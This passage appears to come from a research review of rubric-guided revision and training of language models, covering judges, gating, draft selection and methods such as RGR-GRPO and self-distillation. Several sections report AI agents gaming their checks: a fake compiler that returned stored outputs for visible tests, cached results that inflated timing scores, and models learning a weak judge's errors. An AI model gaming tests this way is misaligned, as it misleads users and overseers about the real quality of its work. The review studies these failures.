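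Both models are long out of date, and the quality of a personal essay is partly a matter of taste. The study is best read as an early demonstration that a judge's scores can rise while human opinion doesn't. It supports grading each draft in a fresh context, although Pombal and colleagues later found that even then a judge can miss its own model's mistakes. The problem also appears in training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the average score for a set of answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when the judge was told not to reward answers merely for claiming to be correct.

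### Faster code that doesn't speed anything up

Newer evidence comes from code optimisation, and it is more objective because researchers can measure speed directly. An appendix to *SpecBench* describes earlier experiments in which Zhao and colleagues gave agents up to 100 steps to improve a score they could see, then checked a related result the agents couldn't see. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5.

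On 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, the agents saw how fast a small piece of GPU code ran on its own. The hidden measure was how fast a whole model using that code trained. On ten ALE-Bench problems, such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw their results on some of the test cases, and the hidden measure covered all the test cases.

In 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. On Kernel-Bench, more revision widened the gap between the share of tasks with visible gains and the share with real gains, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

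Zhao and colleagues count all of these cases as reward hacking, but some may have been honest attempts to speed up the wrong part of the code. If a piece of code takes up 1% of training time, even a large speedup will barely affect the total. For a user who wants faster training, the result is equally disappointing whether or not it came from reward hacking.

In a much more blatant case from *SpecBench* itself, one search for a C compiler produced both a real compiler and a fake. The real one passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The fake recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it for its higher visible score. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed in combination. One database, for example,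 passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Asking the agents to look for reward hacking in their own work gave mixed results. When they reviewed their work after each improvement in the visible score, the reward hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on Kernel-Bench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. When reviews were random, the Kernel-Bench rate fell with a 15% chance of review per step, but not with a 10% or 20% chance. No obvious mechanism would produce that pattern, so chance may explain some of the apparent benefit.

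Changing the measurement can work better. In *PerfAgent* (2026), agents stored the result of a slow calculation on the first run and reused it on later runs, which made the average time look excellent. Timing only the first run cut such tricks from 18 to 3.

Adding more visible tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden results fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. A fuller rubric can help a model that didn't know some of the work was required, but it helps less when the work is too hard for the model.

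### What a sound test would need

A sound test would withhold some criteria from the feedback. Lee and colleagues did this in their half-rubric runs, but their criteria overlap too little for scores on the withheld half to show whether a model had truly improved on the points named in the feedback.

*SpecBench* has a better arrangement because its hidden tests combine features that the visible tests cover one at a time. In Belle's case, the feedback could address whether the draft discussed reformation, while a withheld criterion checked whether it got the parol evidence rule right.

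The final judge should also be different from the one that gave the feedback, but a separate judge isn't enough if it applies the same criterion as the feedback, as GPT-5 did when it graded *CriticGen*'s rewrites. Researchers should test the final judge on material they didn't use to set it up. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

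*Writer-R1* (2026) goes further by scoring the revised texts on a separate writing benchmark. Six models revised their drafts up to four times, using feedback from generated rubrics, and their benchmark scores rose. The study also compares rubric feedback with general feedback from a language model, which helps separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of revising at all. But the benchmark measures writing quality, so the gains don't show that the texts became more accurate.

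Measuring correctness requires a checked answer key that neither the judge nor the feedback reveals to the model. Where no single answer exists, experts could assess the whole draft without knowing whether it was a first attempt or a revision.

The last requirement is a fair comparison with fresh attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) notes that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, so the fair alternative is a majority vote over seven independent answers. With equal compute, repeated sampling beat Self-Refine for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For rubric-guided revision, the fresh attempts should also have access to the criteria. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of seeing the criteria.

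A rubric study could also use placebo feedback, as *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) does on code to separate the effect of revising from the effect of the feedback's content. Some models would receive criteria that their drafts already meet, worded as if the drafts had failed them. If those models improved as much as the ones given criteria their drafts had actually failed, the content of the feedback would have contributed little.

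*RubricRefine* comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its rubrics come from the task and tool documentation rather than from a known answer. Its main test runs the final code and compares the result with the correct value. The table gives average success rates across seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two methods allowed up to five rounds.

| Method | Tasks solved |
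|---|---|
| One attempt | 62% |
| Best of five attempts, chosen by the model's own rating | 62% |
| Best of five attempts, chosen with a task-specific rubric | 69% |
| Revision with a fixed rubric | 78% |
| Revision with a task-specific rubric | 86% |

Extra attempts can't explain the gain, because revising with a task-specific rubric used fewer model calls than using such a rubric to choose among five attempts. Revision was also 2.6 times as fast on GPT-4.1. The gain doesn't seem to depend on a model approving its own work either. GPT-4.1's code had a success rate of 86.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked it and 85.2% when GPT-4.1 did, though the comparison covered only three trials.

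In this setting, revising against a rubric made answers more correct, but the size of the score was an unreliable guide to correctness. A top score still indicated working code reliably enough to justify stopping, even for models whose scores otherwise matched their success rates poorly. A good rubric is also easier to write for this kind of task than for a legal essay or a research report, because tool documentation spells out much of what a correct program has to do.

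## How to decide when to revise and which draft to keep

Even a revision loop that improves answers on average makes some of them worse. A developer can try to avoid this by leaving some drafts unrevised, restricting what the model may change, or going back to the earlier draft if the revision is worse.

| Control | Information it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A gate, which decides whether to revise | Signs in the first draft that revision will help, and usually labelled examples to learn them from | Very little per answer, and it saves the cost of each revision it skips |
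| Edit limits, which restrict what may change | The request and the part of the draft it concerns | An extra model call to plan the edits, or a second model to make them |
| Draft selection, which keeps the better draft | Verdicts on both drafts for the whole rubric | The full cost of every revision, including the rejected ones |

### Deciding whether to revise

In the study of 29 models, Zhang trained gates for unguided revision. Each gate uses only the first answer and data on how the model produced it, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the answer's length, and whether a program could read it. The gate learns from labelled questions which answers revision tends to repair and which it tends to spoil.

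A useful gate has to beat two simpler policies, never revising and always revising. The table gives accuracy under all three, in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BoolQ | 85.3 | 79.4 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
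| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

A gate that decides which revisions to allow should be compared with both revising nothing and revising everything. Llama-3.1-8B's gate greatly improved on the unrevised answers, but revising everything achieved nearly the same accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, revising everything lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, while the gate raised it by 5.2, although the revisions it allowed spoiled 106 answers as well as repairing 276. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate did no better than leaving every answer alone, while revising everything would have gained almost 28 points.

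The gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 settings on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Even on BoolQ, the median gain over never revising was half a point, so Qwen2.5-7B is an unusually good case. Zhang also tested a selector that picked one of the three policies for each model and benchmark. It did worse than never revising in 10 of 82 settings.

Zhang calls these results exploratory. For some of them, the surviving records don't show which version of the gate was used or whether its training questions were separate from the test questions. Any overlap would make the gates look better than they are. The gates also need a lot of labelled data. BoolQ comes with 9,427 training questions, but a developer with a new task would have to collect their own.

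How good a gate has to be depends on the model's initial accuracy. Chen and colleagues, in *The Calibration Floor*, extend the break-even arithmetic to gates. Write $u$ for the share of wrong answers that the gate sends for revision and $v$ for the share of right ones. If the recovery rate $r$ and the harm rate $h$ are the same for the answers it sends as for the rest, the gate raises accuracy when

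$$\frac{u}{v} > \frac{a\,h}{(1-a)\,r}$$

where $a$ is the initial accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the right-hand side is 1.3, so a gate only has to be 1.3 times as likely to send a wrong answer as a right one. If the model started at 95% with the same rates, the gate would have to be about three times as likely.

Chen and colleagues found few settings where gating revisions by the model's confidence could help. The smallest models changed enough answers for a gate to matter, but their confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong. Confidence was more informative in the larger models, but they changed too few answers for a gate to make much difference. Only one setting looked even marginally suitable, and the gain on held-out questions was negligible.

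Other gates are much better at spotting wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the gate in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) scores the right one higher about 96% of the time. Replacing it with a perfect gate would improve the final results only slightly. But the model may revise a wrong answer and still get it wrong, so a gate that spots wrong answers may not predict which revisions will succeed.

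Asking the model whether its answer needs revision requires no labelled data, but this check can fail unnoticed. *Sample More, Reflect Less* tested Reflexion, a method that retries only when the model rejects its own answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B approved its answers to all 300 questions, so it never retried.

A guided loop already stops revising a draft once the judge finds that it passes every criterion. A developer could also stop once a draft meets more criteria than the break-even point. GPT-4.1's reports in the Research Gap Inference study had passed that point before the second round of feedback, so stopping then would have avoided an average loss of 5 points. But the developer would need to estimate the break-even point from earlier runs, and that estimate may not hold for new tasks.

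### Limiting what the revision may change

Limiting edits suits long reports, where a revision can fix one failed criterion and break several others. Chen and colleagues, who built Mr Dre, tested the edit plan and the separate reviser on 75 questions, giving feedback on one failed criterion. The break rates below are percentages, and the other two columns give changes in points from the first report. Citation support is the share of cited claims that their sources back up.

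| Agent | Method of revision | Break rate | Change in coverage | Change in citation support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | No limits | 29.6 | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Edit plan | 16.1 | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Separate reviser | 10.7 | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | No limits | 25.6 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu | Edit plan | 14.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | 9.5 | +5.8 | −8.4 |

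Both remedies clearly reduced the damage to the rubric score. OpenAI's agent lost coverage when it revised without either remedy, but gained coverage with either one. The agents also still met the requested criterion at least as often as before. The separate reviser was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, which suggests that a developer doesn't need a stronger model to preserve more of a report.

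Citation support fell, however, when the separate reviser worked on reports from OpenAI's agent. Sources supported about 75% of the cited claims in the first reports but about 44% after revision, which was worse than the result of revising without limits. One possible reason is that the reviser receives the finished report but not the pages the agent read while writing it, so it may change a claim without checking the source. That wouldn't explain the losses with the edit plan, where the original agent still does the revising. But when Chen and colleagues counted all the claims in OpenAI's reports, cited or not, the share with support fell less with the reviser (9.4 points) than without limits (13.9 points).

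The limits helped less with formatting requests. They reduced the break rate of OpenAI's agent from 19.1% to 14.5% with the plan and 16.8% with the reviser, and DR Tulu's by about one percentage point or less. A plausible reason is that a request to restructure a report or vary its sentences applies to most of the text, so there may be little that an edit plan can exclude from changes.

### Keeping the better draft

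A loop can score both drafts on the whole rubric and return the one with the higher score, even if it isn't the last. This adds almost no computation to a guided loop, which already judges every draft on the whole rubric. But unlike a gate, it can't save the computation spent on a bad revision, because the model has to write the revision before the judge can reject it. *Writer-R1* uses a version of this rule, stopping when a draft scores 0.9 and otherwise returning the draft with the highest score.

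The rule guarantees that the score never falls, as long as the choice of draft and the final score are based on the same verdicts. Keeping the better version of each GPT-4.1 report would also have prevented that 5-point loss. However, the guarantee applies only to the score, and a worse draft can score higher if the judge makes mistakes.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on each criterion, its mistakes are independent, and the first draft meets 7 of 10 criteria. The judge will score the revision higher than the first draft 60% of the time if the revision really meets 8 criteria, and 16% of the time if it really meets only 6.

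A developer could require the revision to win by at least two criteria. In this example, the loop would then accept the worse revision only 4% of the time, but the better one only 29%. The right margin depends on how bad it would be to lose a criterion. If the drafts tie, it seems sensible to keep the earlier one, since the revision has shown no benefit and may have damaged something the rubric doesn't cover.

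In practice, a judge's mistakes on two drafts aren't independent. If the judge misreads a passage that appears in both, it will probably make the same mistake twice, and the two mistakes cancel out when the scores are compared. But a mistake about a new passage affects only the revised draft's score. When Belle's second draft discusses reformation but gets the parol evidence rule wrong, a lenient judge passes the criterion, and the selection rule keeps the draft with the legal error. Choosing among more drafts gives the judge more chances to overrate one, which is how the search in *SpecBench* chose a fake compiler over a real one.

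The rule also doesn't account for anything the rubric leaves out. In Mr Dre, the separate reviser raised average coverage but lowered citation support, so choosing by coverage would often mean keeping the report with worse citations. A separate citation check could be used to reject such revisions. Using a different judge or a panel of judges for the final choice would also help with mistakes that the original judge tends to repeat.

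Few studies directly compare keeping the best draft with keeping the last one. The closest evidence comes from choosing among independent attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* had models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and pick the best, then compared their picks with the most common answer among the eight.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
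| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The small models were bad at choosing among their own solutions. The smallest picked whichever came first about three-quarters of the time. By 7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This test made one quick request to pick the best solution. Scoring each draft separately against a rubric may work better. In *RubricRefine*, models chose better among their attempts with a task-specific rubric than by their own rating.

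### Revising or starting again

The computation used for a revision could instead produce a fresh attempt. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on five sets of mathematics problems. In its method, a model writes eight independent solutions and takes each through four rounds. In every round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it, and corrects it. The method then selects the most common final answer. The main baseline selects the most common answer among eight unrevised solutions.

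| Model | Vote on eight solutions | Vote after revising all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |

Despite these averages, for some models and rounds, revision made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. In one of eight solutions to a geometry problem, the fourth round of revision changed the correct answer, 28°, to a wrong one. Five of the other seven solutions still ended at 28°, so the vote came out right. Voting protects the final answer from occasional bad revisions, as long as those revisions don't all make the same mistake.

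However, the comparison gives both methods the same number of solutions, but revision uses more computation. Each revised solution takes 13 model calls instead of one. If eight solutions take eight times as much computation as one, the published totals imply that revision used about 6 times as much computation as the plain vote for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and more than 20 times as much for the other three models. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation isn't equal. They report the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, but that doesn't show how accurate the plain vote would have been with as much computation as revision.

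The criticism also contributed little to the largest gain. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% to 58.0%, but it still reached 55.6% when the researchers kept the rewriting and removed the criticism. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0% on 150 of these problems with a plain vote over eight solutions. The two set-ups may differ in several ways, but the matching scores suggest that much of the gain comes from a weak baseline.

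A fair comparison gives each method the same amount of computation, because almost any method does better with more. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 70.1% of the time with one sampled answer and 72.0% with Self-Refine. But Self-Refine generated about six times as much text, and voting among sampled answers scored 78.3% with the same amount of text as Self-Refine. *Sample More, Reflect Less* found that Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below a vote that used the same amount of computation in all six of its settings, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

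*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal-budget test that counts all computation on prompts, drafts and revisions. The paper's new method starts with four solutions and revises each until the model reproduces it word for word. The same revision prompt can't change that solution further, so the method keeps its answer and starts a fresh solution. This rule needs no judge or labelled data, but it shows only that revision no longer changes the solution, not that the answer is correct.

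At the largest budget, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well with this method as with a plain vote on three of five competition-level mathematics benchmarks. On the other two, the plain vote was up to 7.3 points better. Revision improved individual solutions by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but it left enough computation for only about a sixth as many votes.

Most of the method's own gain came from starting again with a new solution. On MATH500, it scored 84.6%, compared with 81.5% when it didn't replace finished solutions. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder benchmarks, moving on as soon as a revision left the final answer unchanged raised accuracy by another 2.2 points. On one GPU, the method matched the vote's accuracy on a set of MATH500 problems but was faster, taking a median of 78.5 seconds compared with 176.5 for the vote.

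Bilal and colleagues also found a simple way to predict when revision is worthwhile. They took the number of answers that revision repaired, subtracted the number it spoiled, and divided by the number of revisions. Their method scored 1.3 points higher than the plain vote on average when the result was above 0.25%, and 8.7 points lower when it was negative. A developer could measure this on a sample of questions with known answers before using revision everywhere. The developer should also check why answers improve, since two Gemma 4 settings gained 7 to 14.5 points mainly because revision put answers into the required format.

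These experiments all used unguided revision, so they don't show that fresh attempts beat revision against failed criteria. A failed criterion can give the model information that another unguided attempt wouldn't, and in *RubricRefine*, revision with a task-specific rubric beat choosing among fresh attempts. For essays and reports, where answers can't be matched and counted, the equivalent of a vote is to write several drafts with the rubric in view and keep the one that scores highest. A fair comparison with guided revision would give both methods the same total compute, including the judge's.

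## How failed criteria are used in training

Guided refinement needs a rubric, a judge and more than one draft every time someone uses it. Training could move most of this work to an earlier stage. A model trained on many revised answers, or on many verdicts on its own answers, may meet the criteria in its first draft without being given a rubric.

A model trained on failed criteria can only learn what carries over to new questions. Training on contract disputes might teach it to go through every remedy and work out the damages, but not that the next question will contain a misnamed road. But the trained model sees no criteria at test time, so it can't score well by copying an answer from one of them, as models could in some guided runs.

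### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant on revised answers to make it less harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then has to say how its answer is harmful or illegal, and rewrite the answer to remove the harm. The new answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

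Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and revision, each using one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, leaving out the criticism. They used 182,831 provocative prompts and added helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary ones to keep the model useful.

Here, unlike in guided refinement, no judge decides whether a draft fails a principle, so the model criticises every draft, including any that were already fine. Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful. When they skipped the criticism and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. Removing harmful content is much easier than finding one faulty step in a proof, and a large model can apparently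 do it without a good account of what was wrong.

Scores for harmlessness rose with each revision, while scores for helpfulness fell. Human raters found the model trained on revisions both less harmful and less helpful than the helpful-only model. It was more harmful than a model trained with human labels for harmlessness. The larger improvement came from a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model compared pairs of answers against the principles. Training on revisions was mainly meant to give this stage a better starting point. Too much training in the second stage produced boilerplate, such as telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

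### Adding a refined attempt to reinforcement learning

RGR-GRPO, the method of Bi and colleagues, uses failed criteria directly. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and learns to favour the answers that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails the same criterion, GRPO has no example of an answer that meets it. RGR-GRPO adds an attempt refined against the failed criteria, which is meant to provide one.

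1. The model writes seven answers to a question, and a judge, Qwen3-32B, checks each one against the question's rubric. An answer that meets every factual criterion gets the full reward of 1, even if it fails some criteria about the reasoning process. Any other answer gets its weighted rubric score.
2. The method selects the highest-scoring answer. If it meets every criterion, the model writes an eighth answer in the usual way.
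3. If it doesn't, the model receives the question, the selected answer and its failed criteria, and writes a refined version. This becomes the eighth answer.
4. The judge scores the eighth answer, and the model learns from all eight.

How strongly the model learns from answer $i$ depends on its advantage, which in this version of GRPO is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

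A refined answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The advantage is positive whenever the refined answer scores above the average, even if it scores below the draft it came from. Suppose the first seven answers score 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and a revision of the best one scores 0.6. The average of all eight is 0.39, so the model still learns to write more answers like the worse revision.

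The model wrote the refined answer with help it won't have later, so the update uses the probability $p$ that it would write each token (a word or word fragment) given only the question. Each token in the refined answer contributes in proportion to

$$\frac{p}{p + 0.1}$$

This function rises most steeply when $p$ is small. The same small increase in probability counts about 80 times as much for a token at 1% as for one at 90%. Learning therefore concentrates on the parts of the refined answer that the model was unlikely to write on its own.

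Bi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 questions from several fields. The table gives average scores, in percent, on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| GRPO, rewarding the right final answer | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| GRPO, rewarding the rubric score | 43.6 | 53.7 |
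| RGR-GRPO | 45.5 | 55.8 |

The last two rows show the effect of refinement alone, because both methods use the same rubrics and eight answers per question. Refinement added 1.9 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. With only factual criteria in the rubrics, it added 1.7. These gains are small, and Bi and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, which can exaggerate small differences. However, refinement improved the score in all three comparisons.

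Other ablations on the larger model show that the gain is easily lost. Removing the check in step 2, which prevents unnecessary refinement, lowered the score to 53.8, almost the same as without any refinement. Removing the extra weight on unlikely tokens lowered it to 54.5. Two rival methods that also mixed one assisted answer into each group did worse than ordinary GRPO. One used criticism based on the correct answer and scored 50.6, and the other used answers written by o3 and scored 50.5. Bi and colleagues attribute this to instability caused by answers too unlike the model's own.

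None of these comparisons shows that the failed criteria themselves were responsible, because none includes a version in which the model revised its best answer without seeing them. The paper reports that criteria improved accuracy at test time throughout training, and calls this self-refinement. But in that experiment the criteria appeared in the prompt under the words "Keep in mind the following criteria", so the gain may come from seeing a rubric rather than from revising a failed draft.

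### Training a model to answer as if it had seen the rubric

In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) train a model on the effect of seeing a rubric. Their method doesn't identify failed criteria, and the model never rewrites a draft.

The method uses two copies of one model. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, is given the question, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The student is trained to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Suppose a student answering Belle's question has covered the injunction and is about to write its conclusion. A teacher given the criterion on expectation damages would put more probability on a sentence about money, and the student would learn to do the same.

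The loss is the average disagreement between the two over the $T$ tokens of the student's answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\ \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. $D$ is a clipped Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Clipping limits the influence of extreme disagreements. This loss needs no judge and gives the student a target at every token, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one score.

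Rezaei and colleagues tested four Qwen models on medical and science questions. The table shows rubric-score gains, in points, on held-out questions from the same collection as the training data. GRPO here means ordinary judge-based training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Model | Medical: rubric in prompt | Medical: self-distillation | Medical: GRPO | Science: rubric in prompt | Science: self-distillation | Science: GRPO |
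|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 44.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 31.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.0 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 35.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 46.2 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 35.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 43.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 32.1 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Putting the rubric in the prompt raised scores by 31 to 46 points. Training reproduced about 20% of that gain on medical questions and 11% on science questions. These percentages are rough because the untrained models scored 5 to 9 points higher in the prompting experiment than in the training experiment.

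The large shortfall makes sense if a rubric mostly supplies information specific to one question. On *REFINEBENCH*, too, most of the gain from guidance came from telling the model what the answer should contain. A student model can learn general habits, such as mentioning when a patient should seek urgent care, but it can't predict the particular facts that an unseen rubric will require.

When Rezaei and colleagues included two outside benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchQA, self-distillation gained an average of 6.1 points on medical tasks and 4.9 on science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most results come from a single training run, so the two methods are best treated as equal here. Self-distillation needed far fewer judge calls than GRPO, which used about a million for the medical training and 1.6 million for the science.

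The tie also depends on a weak judge. With GPT-oss-120B as the judge, GRPO on Qwen-2.5-7B scored about the same as self-distillation on medical questions (36.7 against 36.8) and higher on science (39.2 against 35.9).

Rezaei and colleagues also checked whether answers became more accurate. A language model extracted the medical claims in Qwen-2.5-7B's answers and checked each one. Before training, answers contained 15.8 claims on average, of which 30.5% (about 5) were false. After GRPO, they contained 38.4, of which 45.1% (about 17) were false. After self-distillation, they contained 25.8, of which 35.1% (about 9) were false. The audit relies on a language model's judgement, but it suggests that both methods raised the rubric score while adding false statements.

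The teacher can also be a poor guide, since it met only 62% to 92% of the weighted criteria even with the rubric in its prompt. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) addresses this by having the teacher answer each training question first and discarding questions on which its answer misses any criterion. The teacher's reasoning may also mention the rubric, which the student never sees, so Rezaei and colleagues excluded the reasoning text from the loss, which raised scores by 2 to 4 points.

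In another experiment, the teacher received a good answer instead of the rubric, which the same model had used to write that answer. On medical questions, the students' peak scores were 2 to 3 points lower than when the teacher had the rubric itself. A single answer may omit some criteria or commit to one way of organising the material, which is also a reason to be cautious about training on a single revised draft.

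Related methods vary what the teacher sees. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the rubrics are learned in an earlier stage of training. *RISED* (2026), which covers agents, shows the teacher criteria for desirable behaviour and uses negative criteria to steer the attempts that the student learns from.

### Models that write their own criteria first

A model could also keep using a rubric after training if it writes the rubric itself. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a list of criteria and then an answer that follows them. The model writes only one draft of the answer and does not revise it.

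Training began with 5,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash to teach the model the format. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a separate checking model scored each answer against a supplied rubric and against the rubric written by the model being trained. Rewarding a model for meeting its own criteria encourages it to write easy ones. Yu and colleagues partly guarded against this with a third reward, which is highest for a list of ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. This reward limits the number of criteria but doesn't stop a model from writing ten trivial ones.

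The table compares versions of the training. The first results column shows the average score on three instruction-following tests. The second shows the accuracy of a judge that used the model's rubrics to assess other answers.

| Answers rewarded for meeting | Following instructions | Judging with the model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (format training only) | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| The supplied rubric | 56.8 | 74.6 |
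| The model's own rubric | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6 |

A model that was also trained against the supplied rubrics, but reasoned freely instead of writing a rubric first, scored 54.0, so writing criteria first helped by up to 3.9 points. Programs check the answers in two of the three tests, so the gain isn't only in a judge's ratings. But the gain was uneven. On IFBench, one of those two tests, the best version scored 24.8%, the same as the free-reasoning model before reinforcement learning.

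Training the model only against its own rubrics improved its answers but made its rubrics worse for judging other answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that the criteria had become private reminders for the model. The model also followed its own rubrics more consistently, meeting 69% of its weighted criteria on IFEval, compared with 59% after format training.

Recognising a requirement evidently does not ensure that a model meets it. In one example, a user asked for advice in capital letters, using no more than 30 words. The free-reasoning model noted the requirements, checked its answer, and wrongly concluded that it had met them all.

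### Practising on past mistakes

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to correct mathematics errors without a rubric. The model is told that its solution was wrong, but not why.

Li and colleagues alternate ordinary GRPO training with practice at correction. During ordinary training, they collect wrong solutions to questions that the model answers correctly in roughly a third to two-thirds of 12 attempts. Every fifth iteration, the model sees some of those solutions, analyses what went wrong, and writes a corrected version. It gets a reward if the new final answer is right, but the reward changes only how it writes the analysis. This is meant to teach the model which diagnoses lead to successful corrections, rather than have it memorise solutions.

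The table gives average first-answer accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks for two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.8 | 74.6 |
| A prompt to check the answer, no training | 59.2 | 74.6 |
| GRPO | 62.5 | 76.4 |
| ScRPO | 64.8 | 77.8 |
| ScRPO, rewarding the whole correction | 63.4 | 76.1 |

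ScRPO beat GRPO by 2.3 and 1.4 points, so practice correcting errors seems to have improved the models' first answers a little. When the reward applied to the whole correction, the larger model did slightly worse than with plain GRPO, which supports rewarding only the analysis.

The models also got better at correcting errors. The smaller model's success rate on its collected errors rose from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0%, and the larger one's from 15.2% to 31.9%. These rates are still surprisingly low, given that each model had recently answered every question in its collection correctly in at least four of 12 fresh attempts. Even after training, starting over might have worked better than correcting a wrong solution. The comparison isn't exact, since a few lucky attempts could bring a harder question into the collection.

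### Learning the judge's preferences

When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward, the model learns from the judge's mistakes too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B against one judge and regrading its answers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The other used GPT-oss-120B, which agreed on 92% of each.

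Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the runs with the weak judge, most of the apparent new successes were ones that no panel member accepted. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores from the training judge kept rising. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge for the GRPO models in the self-distillation study, which may explain some of their false claims.

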